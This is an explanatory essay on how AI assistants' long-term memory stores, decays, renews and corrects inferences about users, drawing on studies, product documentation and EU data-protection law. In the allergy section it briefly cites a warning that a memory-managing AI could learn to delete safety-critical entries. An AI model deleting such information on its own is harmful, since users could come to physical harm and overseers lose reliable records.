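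In a simulation where users' preferences reversed, the success rate after the reversal was 13.8 percent with a memory that kept every entry active, 83.7 percent with no memory, and 87.2 percent with TEPA plus an extra check on new entries. So outdated preferences did great harm, and withdrawing them repaired it. Over the whole simulation, however, TEPA did no better than having no memory, so the test doesn't show that remembering preferences was useful. The simulation also used simple programs instead of a language model to make decisions.

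TEPA depends on the system recognising that two statements share a key. This is obvious for "I live in Leeds" and "I moved to York", but "Explain this properly" and "prefers brief answers" share a key only if a model identifies both as being about answer length. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that keys are harder to extract when the conflict is implicit.

An agent can check a remembered claim by asking the user again. She is the best authority on her own preferences, and her answer can correct a claim that was never true. But she won't put up with many questions, and the agent has to notice when it needs to ask.

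In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) gave four models a possible memory and a later situation, and had them choose whether to store the memory, use it once, check an outside source or ask the user. A memory of last month's opening hours calls for a check, while the request "Make it like last time" calls for a question if it could refer to several earlier occasions. When given a written policy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to check in all 18 cases where it should have, and to ask in 8 of the 12 where it should have. The other models were also better at checking than at asking, but with only 12 cases that called for asking, most of the differences could be due to chance.

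The choice also depended on the format. When the models had to call a tool instead of naming an action, one of them, Gemma, never asked the user anything. The prompt's wording also changed, so the tools may not have been the cause. Still, builders would be unwise to rely on the model to realise that it should ask. They can have ordinary code trigger the question, for example when an inferred entry is about to affect an important action and has had no new support for a month.

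### When use renews a memory

Many decay rules make an exception for entries that the agent uses. The idea comes from psychology, where people forget less quickly what they have recalled often. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, built it into a memory for companion chatbots, where they thought forgetting would seem more natural. The retention of a memory is

*R = e^(−t/S),*

where *t* is the time since the last recall and *S* is the strength of the memory. *S* starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to *S* and resets *t* to zero.

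If *t* is in days, an entry's retention falls to 37 percent one day after the system stores it. After 20 recalls, *S* is 21, and the same drop takes 21 days.

This rule preserves the system's misreading of the hurried user. "Prefers brief answers" is relevant to almost any reply, so the system recalls it in every session. After 20 sessions, its strength is 21. A new entry that contradicts it, such as "asked for a full explanation of database indexes", starts with a strength of 1 and comes up only when she asks about databases. The contrary evidence fades within days, while the error becomes more durable each time it shapes an answer. The system's own search caused every recall, and she has done nothing to confirm the entry.

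Zhong and colleagues call their model exploratory and highly simplified, and didn't design it to check facts. Their 194 test questions measured whether the chatbot recalled the right memories and responded appropriately, not whether wrong memories faded.

Newer systems also keep facts longer when they are used. In Edogun and colleagues' design, the main store drops an ordinary fact after 46 turns if no search returns it. A fact retrieved ten times lasts 206 turns from the latest retrieval. Because, as they put it, "reading the memory writes to it", they had to open the store in read-only mode so that their test questions wouldn't change it. In *NeuSymMS* (2026), a short-term fact becomes long-term after three uses and is dropped if it isn't used within 24 hours. Preferences go straight into long-term memory.

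Copilot's current rule is stricter. According to GitHub's documentation, the system deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and the timer may restart when Copilot has both validated an entry and used it. Validation can catch errors in facts about a codebase, because each fact cites the code that supports it and Copilot compares the two. For a user's preferences, Copilot uses "its best judgment", helped by citations that may include the user's own words. The hurried user did ask for one-line answers, so quoting her would make the misreading look correct.

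A memory that goes unused isn't necessarily worthless. *Causal Memory Policy* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) examined systems that decide what to keep by estimating how much each memory helps. A memory that the search never returns can't help, so its estimated value is close to zero whatever it contains. This was the case for 54 percent of the memories needed to answer questions in LongMemEval.

As a remedy, Behnam and Wang reserve a few places in the model's input for randomly chosen memories. With this change, the chance of ranking a needed memory above an unneeded one rose from 54 to 66 percent, where guessing would give 50. Random entries such as "asked for a full explanation" would also occasionally give the model evidence against its profile of the user, though they would add some irrelevant text.

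A simpler safeguard is to store two dates with each entry, one for the last time the agent used it and one for the last time the user independently supported it. Only the second should delay expiry. If the entry is that the user prefers short answers, a request for a short answer in a new situation would count as support, but "thanks" after a short answer wouldn't.

### How short the half-life has to be

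The model of one stored line from earlier shows what decay can achieve. In that model, *L* is the log-odds of the error, *w* is the extra weight the old summary gets at each rewrite, and fair reading of the user's feedback lowers *L* by an average of 0.34 per session. With a half-life of *h* sessions, the average update becomes

*L(next) = (1 + w) × 2^(−1/h) × L − 0.34.*

At odds of 4 to 1, *L* is 1.39. With *w* = 0.3 and no decay, the error grows. For it to shrink, the decay factor has to satisfy

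*2^(−1/h) < (1.39 + 0.34) / (1.3 × 1.39) ≈ 0.957,*

which means a half-life below about 16 sessions.

Decay also weakens the summary's confidence in true preferences. Suppose the user does like worked examples, the summary lists the odds as 4 to 1, and nothing in the next 16 sessions bears on it. If rewriting leaves that line unchanged, a half-life of 16 sessions halves its log-odds, and the odds fall to 2 to 1.

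| Half-life | Average change in the error's log-odds in the first session | Odds of the true preference after 16 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.08 | 4 to 1 |
| 30 sessions | +0.04 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 16 sessions | About 0 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 sessions | −0.04 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5 sessions | −0.16 | 1.2 to 1 |

Even with a ten-session half-life, the agent corrects the error slowly. The odds take about 11 sessions to reach 1:1, compared with four for a fair reader who counts no evidence twice.

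The 16-session limit on the half-life also applies only to an error at 4 to 1 with feedback in every session. If the error has reached 20 to 1, the half-life has to be below about 4.5 sessions. If only one session in ten contains feedback but the model rewrites the line every time, the half-life has to be below about 3 sessions even at 4 to 1. With such a short half-life, the agent would forget nearly everything the user doesn't keep repeating.

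It is therefore better to fix the rewriting first. Reducing *w* from 0.3 to 0.1, with no decay, lowers the error's log-odds by 0.20 in the first session. This corrects the error faster than a five-session half-life does, without losing any true preferences. Decay is more useful against errors the builder hasn't anticipated.

### Matching the rule to the content

| Content | Example | Main rule | What should renew or end it |
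|---|---|---|---|
| Dated plan | "Flies to Singapore on 12 July" | Fixed date | The date passes, or the user changes the plan |
| Inferred taste | "Prefers brief answers" | Gradual decay | Independent evidence from the user |
| Active goal | "Is learning Spanish" | Replacement, then a question | The user finishes, pauses or drops it |
| Safety-relevant constraint | "Is allergic to peanuts" | No automatic expiry | An explicit statement from the user |

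When the system stores a dated plan, it has to convert a phrase like "next Saturday" into the calendar date of the event, since the date of the conversation doesn't show when the plan ends. *Fortunate Recall* also raises the weight of a deadline as it approaches and drops it afterwards, whereas ordinary decay would lower the weight as the deadline approached.

An inferred preference should fade quickly unless the user shows it again in new situations. Its half-life could start at ten sessions and grow each time that happens. The five requests in the deadline week would count as one situation, so "prefers brief answers" would fade over the summer unless the agent found more evidence. A preference the user has stated as general, such as "I always want metric units", can last much longer.

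Active goals often have no end date, and an agent can't tell from silence alone whether the user has dropped one. Someone who hasn't mentioned learning Spanish for two months may have given up, or may be taking lessons without the agent's help. *Fortunate Recall* marks projects as active, done or paused, which avoids treating an unmentioned goal as finished. The agent can ask about such a goal when it next becomes relevant, for example when the user plans a trip to Madrid.

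A recorded allergy shouldn't expire, because people rarely mention their allergies and forgetting one could be fatal. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a system trained to manage its own memory could learn to delete safety-critical information. The agent also shouldn't remove an allergy just because the user seems to imply it has changed. If a user with a peanut allergy asks for a peanut sauce recipe, she may be cooking for someone else, so the agent should ask and keep the entry until she answers.

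Only some health entries belong in this group. *Fortunate Recall* keeps a chronic illness such as diabetes for much longer than flu. An agent that never forgot the flu would soon give inappropriate advice.

An entry that never expires also needs stronger evidence when it is first stored. Edogun and colleagues exempt core facts about who the user is from decay, which they describe as a policy decision rather than a measured result. If a model wrongly filed "prefers brief answers" as a core fact, that exemption would lock it in. The same could happen if a user asked for a nut-free birthday cake for a colleague and the model recorded the user as "allergic to nuts". Keeping that entry for now is safer than ignoring it, but the agent should confirm it with the user before making it permanent.

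## Letting users see and correct the summary

Suppose the hurried user opens her assistant's memory settings in July, finds "prefers brief answers" and changes it to "usually wants the reasons explained". She knows better than any auditor how she likes her answers, so this ought to settle the matter. But her correction will change the next conversation only if four things go right:

1. The system shows her the line.
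2. She notices that it is wrong.
3. The system replaces the old claim wherever it appears, instead of adding hers beside it.
4. The next rewrite doesn't rebuild the old claim from the chats of her deadline week.

### What ChatGPT lets users see and change

ChatGPT's settings include a page with a summary of its synthesised memory. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, users can read the highlights there, add or update information about themselves, and tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. For more detail, they have to ask ChatGPT in a chat.

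According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT's summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A note such as "prefers brief answers" could therefore shape every reply without appearing in the summary. The list of sources that ChatGPT sometimes shows below an answer can also be incomplete.

Most of the controls change one layer of memory and leave another in place:

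| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original source |
| Deletes the summary and turns memory off | The remembered information in the summary goes | Past chats, which ChatGPT may use again if memory is turned back on |
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Any separate saved memory made from it |
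| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that entry | Mentions of the same fact in past chats |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |

Users can also type a correction into the summary, which is the hurried user's best option if the line appears there. "Don't mention this again" is less useful to her, because ChatGPT answers briefly without ever mentioning the preference. To remove the evidence, she would have to find every chat in which she asked for one-line answers, and those chats also contain her work. The help page doesn't explain whether later updates can override a typed correction.

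Willison quotes Anthropic describing Claude's memory as a single summary that users can view and edit. Android Authority reports that users of Google's Gemini, by contrast, often have to delete whole chats they suspect of causing odd behaviour.

### Separate entries or automatic upkeep

Some ChatGPT users want to keep the older list of saved memories. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, the user Deltarune argues that an automatic summary can't reliably preserve precise details, exceptions and priorities. Another user in the thread had stored working rules in the list, such as patching drafts instead of rewriting them. When a rule was wrong, the user could find and delete it. They now want to pin exact entries so the system can't merge or reword them. A forum representative replied that the summary isn't meant to replace saved memories,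 and the help page describes a setting for switching back to them where it is available.

The argument for updating memory automatically is that people don't maintain lists. Thurrott quotes OpenAI as explaining that the old system relied on users to manage updates by hand. Deltarune describes saved memories as information that users store on purpose, but in the study of 80 donated histories, ChatGPT had created 96 percent of the memories without being asked. Even so, the list was easier to check than a prose profile.

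Each argument is right about some entries. A rule for editing drafts should keep its exact wording, while an entry about a planned trip should change once the trip is over. A builder can let users pin the entries they have written or confirmed and let the system maintain the rest. A pinned entry can still go out of date, so it needs a visible date and an occasional check.

### Errors that users don't notice

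Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes what happens without such a check. He had told his research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work. Much of the best material in his field then began appearing as preprints and company reports, and the tool filtered it out for months. He saw no error message, because "the only symptom of a rule like that is an absence". Colleagues kept sending him papers that the tool should have found, and eventually he read the file. He had written this rule himself, and a user is even less likely to look for one that the system wrote.

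Some users don't know there is a summary to look for. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of interviewees believed a model's memory lasts for only one chat window. Some users who believe this start a new chat to clear a bad instruction. If the hurried user did that and still got two-sentence answers, she would probably blame the model.

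Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an assistant to forget something. Participants often didn't know whether the system had stored the information. Those who tried to delete it had trouble searching long lists, and some still doubted afterwards that it was gone. The researchers recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so the survey can't show how common these problems are.

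Users therefore need more than a page where they can correct the summary. The assistant could show each new line the first time it affects an answer, with a link to the messages it was based on. It could also mark which lines are guesses, since those are most worth reading.

### How people react to conclusions about them

Showing people guesses about themselves might upset them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* tested this with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States.

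The study separates *memory*, facts extracted from what the user wrote, from *inference*, a conclusion the user never stated. If someone asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, the request is a memory, but that she gets on badly with her manager would be an inference. Similarly, "Asked for one-line answers in the week of 11 May" is a memory, and "prefers brief answers" is an inference. A memory summary can contain both, often worded the same way.

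The researchers built a tool that drew inferences from each participant's exported ChatGPT history and linked each inference to the messages it was based on. Each participant picked six inferences that stood out, one from each category, such as interests, relationships or goals. The tool then added the remaining inference it rated most sensitive in each category. One participant had only 11 inferences instead of 12, which left 215 for people to rate on five-point scales.

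Participants reacted mostly with curiosity. Their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, though 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One participant objected to the inference that she might be socially isolated. She hadn't expected the system to be able to work that out, though she didn't dispute it.

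People rated 77 percent of the inferences as accurate and 7 percent as neutral, and considered the remaining 34 wrong. They were uncomfortable with 22 of those 34, but the other third or so didn't bother them much, so discomfort is an unreliable sign of a misreading.

The tool wrongly treated a detail from a pasted job description as a fact about the applicant, and one participant's single request as a habit. That participant wanted to be able to reply, "you're wrong. Like, I only asked you one time."

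Participants wanted different remedies for different problems:

- They wanted to *correct* or withdraw a conclusion that was wrong.
- They wanted to *restrict* one that was accurate but private, so that the platform could keep it without passing it on.
- They wanted one that was useful only for a particular task to expire, which the researchers call *decay*.

Respondents' comfort also varied with who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools acted on it. The survey paired each recipient with one purpose, so it can't separate the effect of the recipient from that of the purpose.

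These figures don't measure the accuracy of ChatGPT's own memory, because the researchers' tool produced the inferences and half of them were selected because they were sensitive. The participants were also few, fairly young and very familiar with AI. The study is better evidence that people can make useful distinctions when they see a claim next to its source. Participants used the source messages to decide what to correct and what to restrict, which they couldn't do on a page that shows only the conclusions.

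### Corrections stored beside the old claim

Once the user has objected, the system has to store the objection properly. This is easiest when the correction arrives before extraction. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes Alice, who becomes an administrator and loses the role the same day. Mem0 and LangMem both recorded the reversal when the session included it, but otherwise kept the record of her promotion. In MIST, too, memory did much less harm when users admitted a mistake in the same conversation.

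A later correction has to compete with whatever the system has already written. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, using 190 questions and four memory frameworks. They planted an old answer to each question in memory. In one condition, the system then retrieved that answer six times, each time storing a new record derived from it. Finally, they added a verified correction.

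With a single copy of the old answer, the model never repeated it after the correction and answered 98 percent of the questions correctly. With six derived copies, it gave the old answer 19.5 to 23.2 percent of the time, depending on the framework, and accuracy fell to between 64 and 68 percent. Retrieving the old answer repeatedly without writing anything did no harm. The copies stayed prominent in the search results through 30 further queries after the system stopped adding records.

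The hurried user's summary could contain similar copies. The line "Prefers brief answers" may have led the system to write "keep explanations to two lines" in a note about her database project. If she edits only the line she can see, the system will still follow the note and give her short answers.

The researchers' remedy traces records to their common source. The model sees at most one record from each source, and once a verified correction arrives, the old records no longer count as current evidence. With DeepSeek, the full method, which also gives the model the corrected fact, reduced old answers from 10.6 to 2.8 percent and raised accuracy from 82.5 to 92.0 percent. Hiding the old claims without supplying a replacement left accuracy at only 63.7 percent.

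A correction page should let users replace a wrong entry as well as delete it. If a user deletes "prefers brief answers" without adding something like "usually wants the reasons explained", the model has no stated preference to follow. In a small test, *HabitusMem* found that models handled replaced preferences much better than withdrawn ones.

The benchmark supplied the links between records, but a real system would have to save those links itself. The method also made answers worse when the correction was missing or unreliable. The questions had definite answers, so the percentages don't predict how often a corrected preference would persist.

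### Corrections that don't last

One journalist tested this informally on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. During a chat about a trip, she falsely mentioned a favourite author. In a new chat, all three assistants named that author. She then corrected the claim once, in passing. Gemini accepted the correction, but Claude and ChatGPT named the same author again in the next chat.

After blunter, repeated corrections, both stopped making the claim. Claude's stored entry recorded that the author was *not* her favourite. ChatGPT also answered correctly, but its memory summary still contained the false claim. She concluded that ChatGPT was relying on the recent chats in which she had corrected it. When she deleted the chats about the author, ChatGPT returned to the false answer. The summary changed only after she made several more explicit corrections in different chats.

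This was one person's test of one fact, and she deliberately didn't edit the summaries by hand, so it can't show how well manual editing works. It does show why a right answer in the next chat is weak evidence that a correction has worked. It also suggests correcting and checking the stored summary before deleting the chats.

The opposite failure can occur when the system rebuilds its summary from old logs. If the hurried user deletes the line but keeps her chats, the system will find the same five requests at the next rebuild and may draw the same conclusion. A claim can also return during ordinary rewriting, as happened with Choi and colleagues' agent, whose corrected location later became wrong again.

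To prevent this, a builder can store each correction as a separate record that every later rewrite has to read:

*Rejected by user on 3 July: "prefers brief answers" | replacement: usually wants the reasons explained | applies to: evidence before 3 July*

The date matters because her taste may change later, and a permanent ban on the old line would lock in the correction. As with other outdated entries, the answering model should receive only the replacement.

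A record that a user rejected an entry conflicts with a request to forget. If she wants the mention of an illness removed for privacy, a note that she rejected the entry still reveals the illness. In that case, the system can delete the text of the claim and block the source messages from future extraction.

### Accuracy and correction in EU law

The European Union also regulates the correction of personal data through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(d), which the Carter Center quotes, requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that is inaccurate given the purposes of the processing.

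Article 16 gives people a matching right to have inaccurate data about themselves rectified without undue delay and incomplete data completed, including by adding a supplementary statement, according to Agencia Tributaria's *Right to rectification*. The hurried user could ask for "during a deadline week in May" to be added to her entry. That would make the record fairer, but a model might still follow the old claim, so the builder would have to test whether the model's answers change.

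According to the legal commentary *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, the controller must keep personal data accurate without waiting for the person to ask. The commentary traces the concern to a 1983 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court warned about personality profiles that people can't adequately check. On this reading, a builder who provides a correction page must still look for errors.

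People also need to know what a controller holds before they can correct it. PANELFIT's *Related articles and recitals* links rectification to the rights to information and access for this reason. It adds that the controller may need to restrict the use of disputed data while checking it. For a memory system, this could mean keeping a disputed line of the summary out of the model's input until someone has resolved the dispute.

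It is less settled how these rules apply to inferences, which neither provision mentions. If "prefers brief answers" is a statement about the user, it is false and she can ask for its correction. A company might instead call it a record of what its model concluded, which would be accurate even if the conclusion was wrong. The wording about purposes favours the user, because the company stores the line to answer her well, and a false line defeats that purpose. But it is harder to decide what would make "may be socially isolated" inaccurate, or whose word should count.

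In its checklist for the similar UK law, the data protection regulator, the ICO, says records should clearly identify matters of opinion and, where appropriate, whose opinion it is. It also recommends keeping a note of any challenge to the data's accuracy. A builder who labels inferences and keeps a record of corrections would be doing much the same, though that wouldn't by itself settle whether a particular inference is lawful.

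### When to ask the user

Most users will rarely open a settings page, and in Kaneko's simulations they let most wrong values pass even when the assistant mentioned them. So the agent sometimes has to ask. A rough rule is to ask when

*P(entry is wrong) × cost of acting on the error > cost of the question.*

Suppose a question takes ten seconds of the user's time. If there is a 5 percent chance that "prefers video calls" is wrong, and a mistaken invitation to her editor would take half an hour to sort out, the expected loss is 90 seconds, so asking is worthwhile. If there is a 20 percent chance that "prefers brief answers" is wrong, and she would need 15 seconds to get a thin answer expanded, the expected loss is only three seconds. Asking for the sake of one answer would be a nuisance, but over 100 answers the expected loss reaches five minutes, so it is worth asking once. These figures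 are invented, and 15 seconds is far too low if the missing explanation would have prevented a slow database.

This gives the agent two occasions to ask the user. One is before a consequential action, such as sending a message, spending money or sharing information with another service. Participants in the inference study were least comfortable with outside tools acting on conclusions about them, and some wanted to approve each action. The other is before the agent relies on an inference that could be dangerous if wrong, such as one about an allergy, or that will shape hundreds of answers.

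The system shouldn't store an intrusive inference that has no clear use, or ask the user to confirm it. Asking a user whether she is socially isolated could upset her more than the stored inference would, and the agent rarely needs to know. In the inference study, people thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to have.

The agent should also limit its questions, because people who see too many will approve them without reading. One memory question per session is a reasonable starting point, with no repeat until there is new evidence. Confirmations of irreversible actions shouldn't count towards the limit, and the agent can include the remembered detail in the confirmation it would request anyway. Less urgent doubts can wait for a monthly review of perhaps five lines. The inference study doesn't settle how to balance effort and control, so a builder should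 measure how often people answer and how often they change anything.

Standing rules can reduce the number of questions. Xu and colleagues built FENCE, a system that lets users choose categories such as health or finances and keeps any conversation that touches on them out of long-term memory. Fifteen people compared it with ordinary after-the-fact controls in sessions of about an hour and found it more usable and trustworthy. They liked setting a rule once instead of managing each disclosure. The study didn't cover long-term use. Categories like these also wouldn't block a note such as "prefers brief answers", which isn't tied to a sensitive topic.

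A gate like this could also block corrections, so it needs an exception for them. If a user writes, "I don't have diabetes, I was asking for my father," the system may classify the conversation as health-related and keep it out of memory, while an older entry still lists her as diabetic.

The wording of a question affects how reliable the answer is. A user may say yes to "You prefer short answers, right?" without much thought. A better question gives the evidence and an alternative: "You asked for one-line answers in the week of 11 May. Was that just for the deadline, or should I keep answers short?" If the user ignores the question, the entry should stay marked as a guess.
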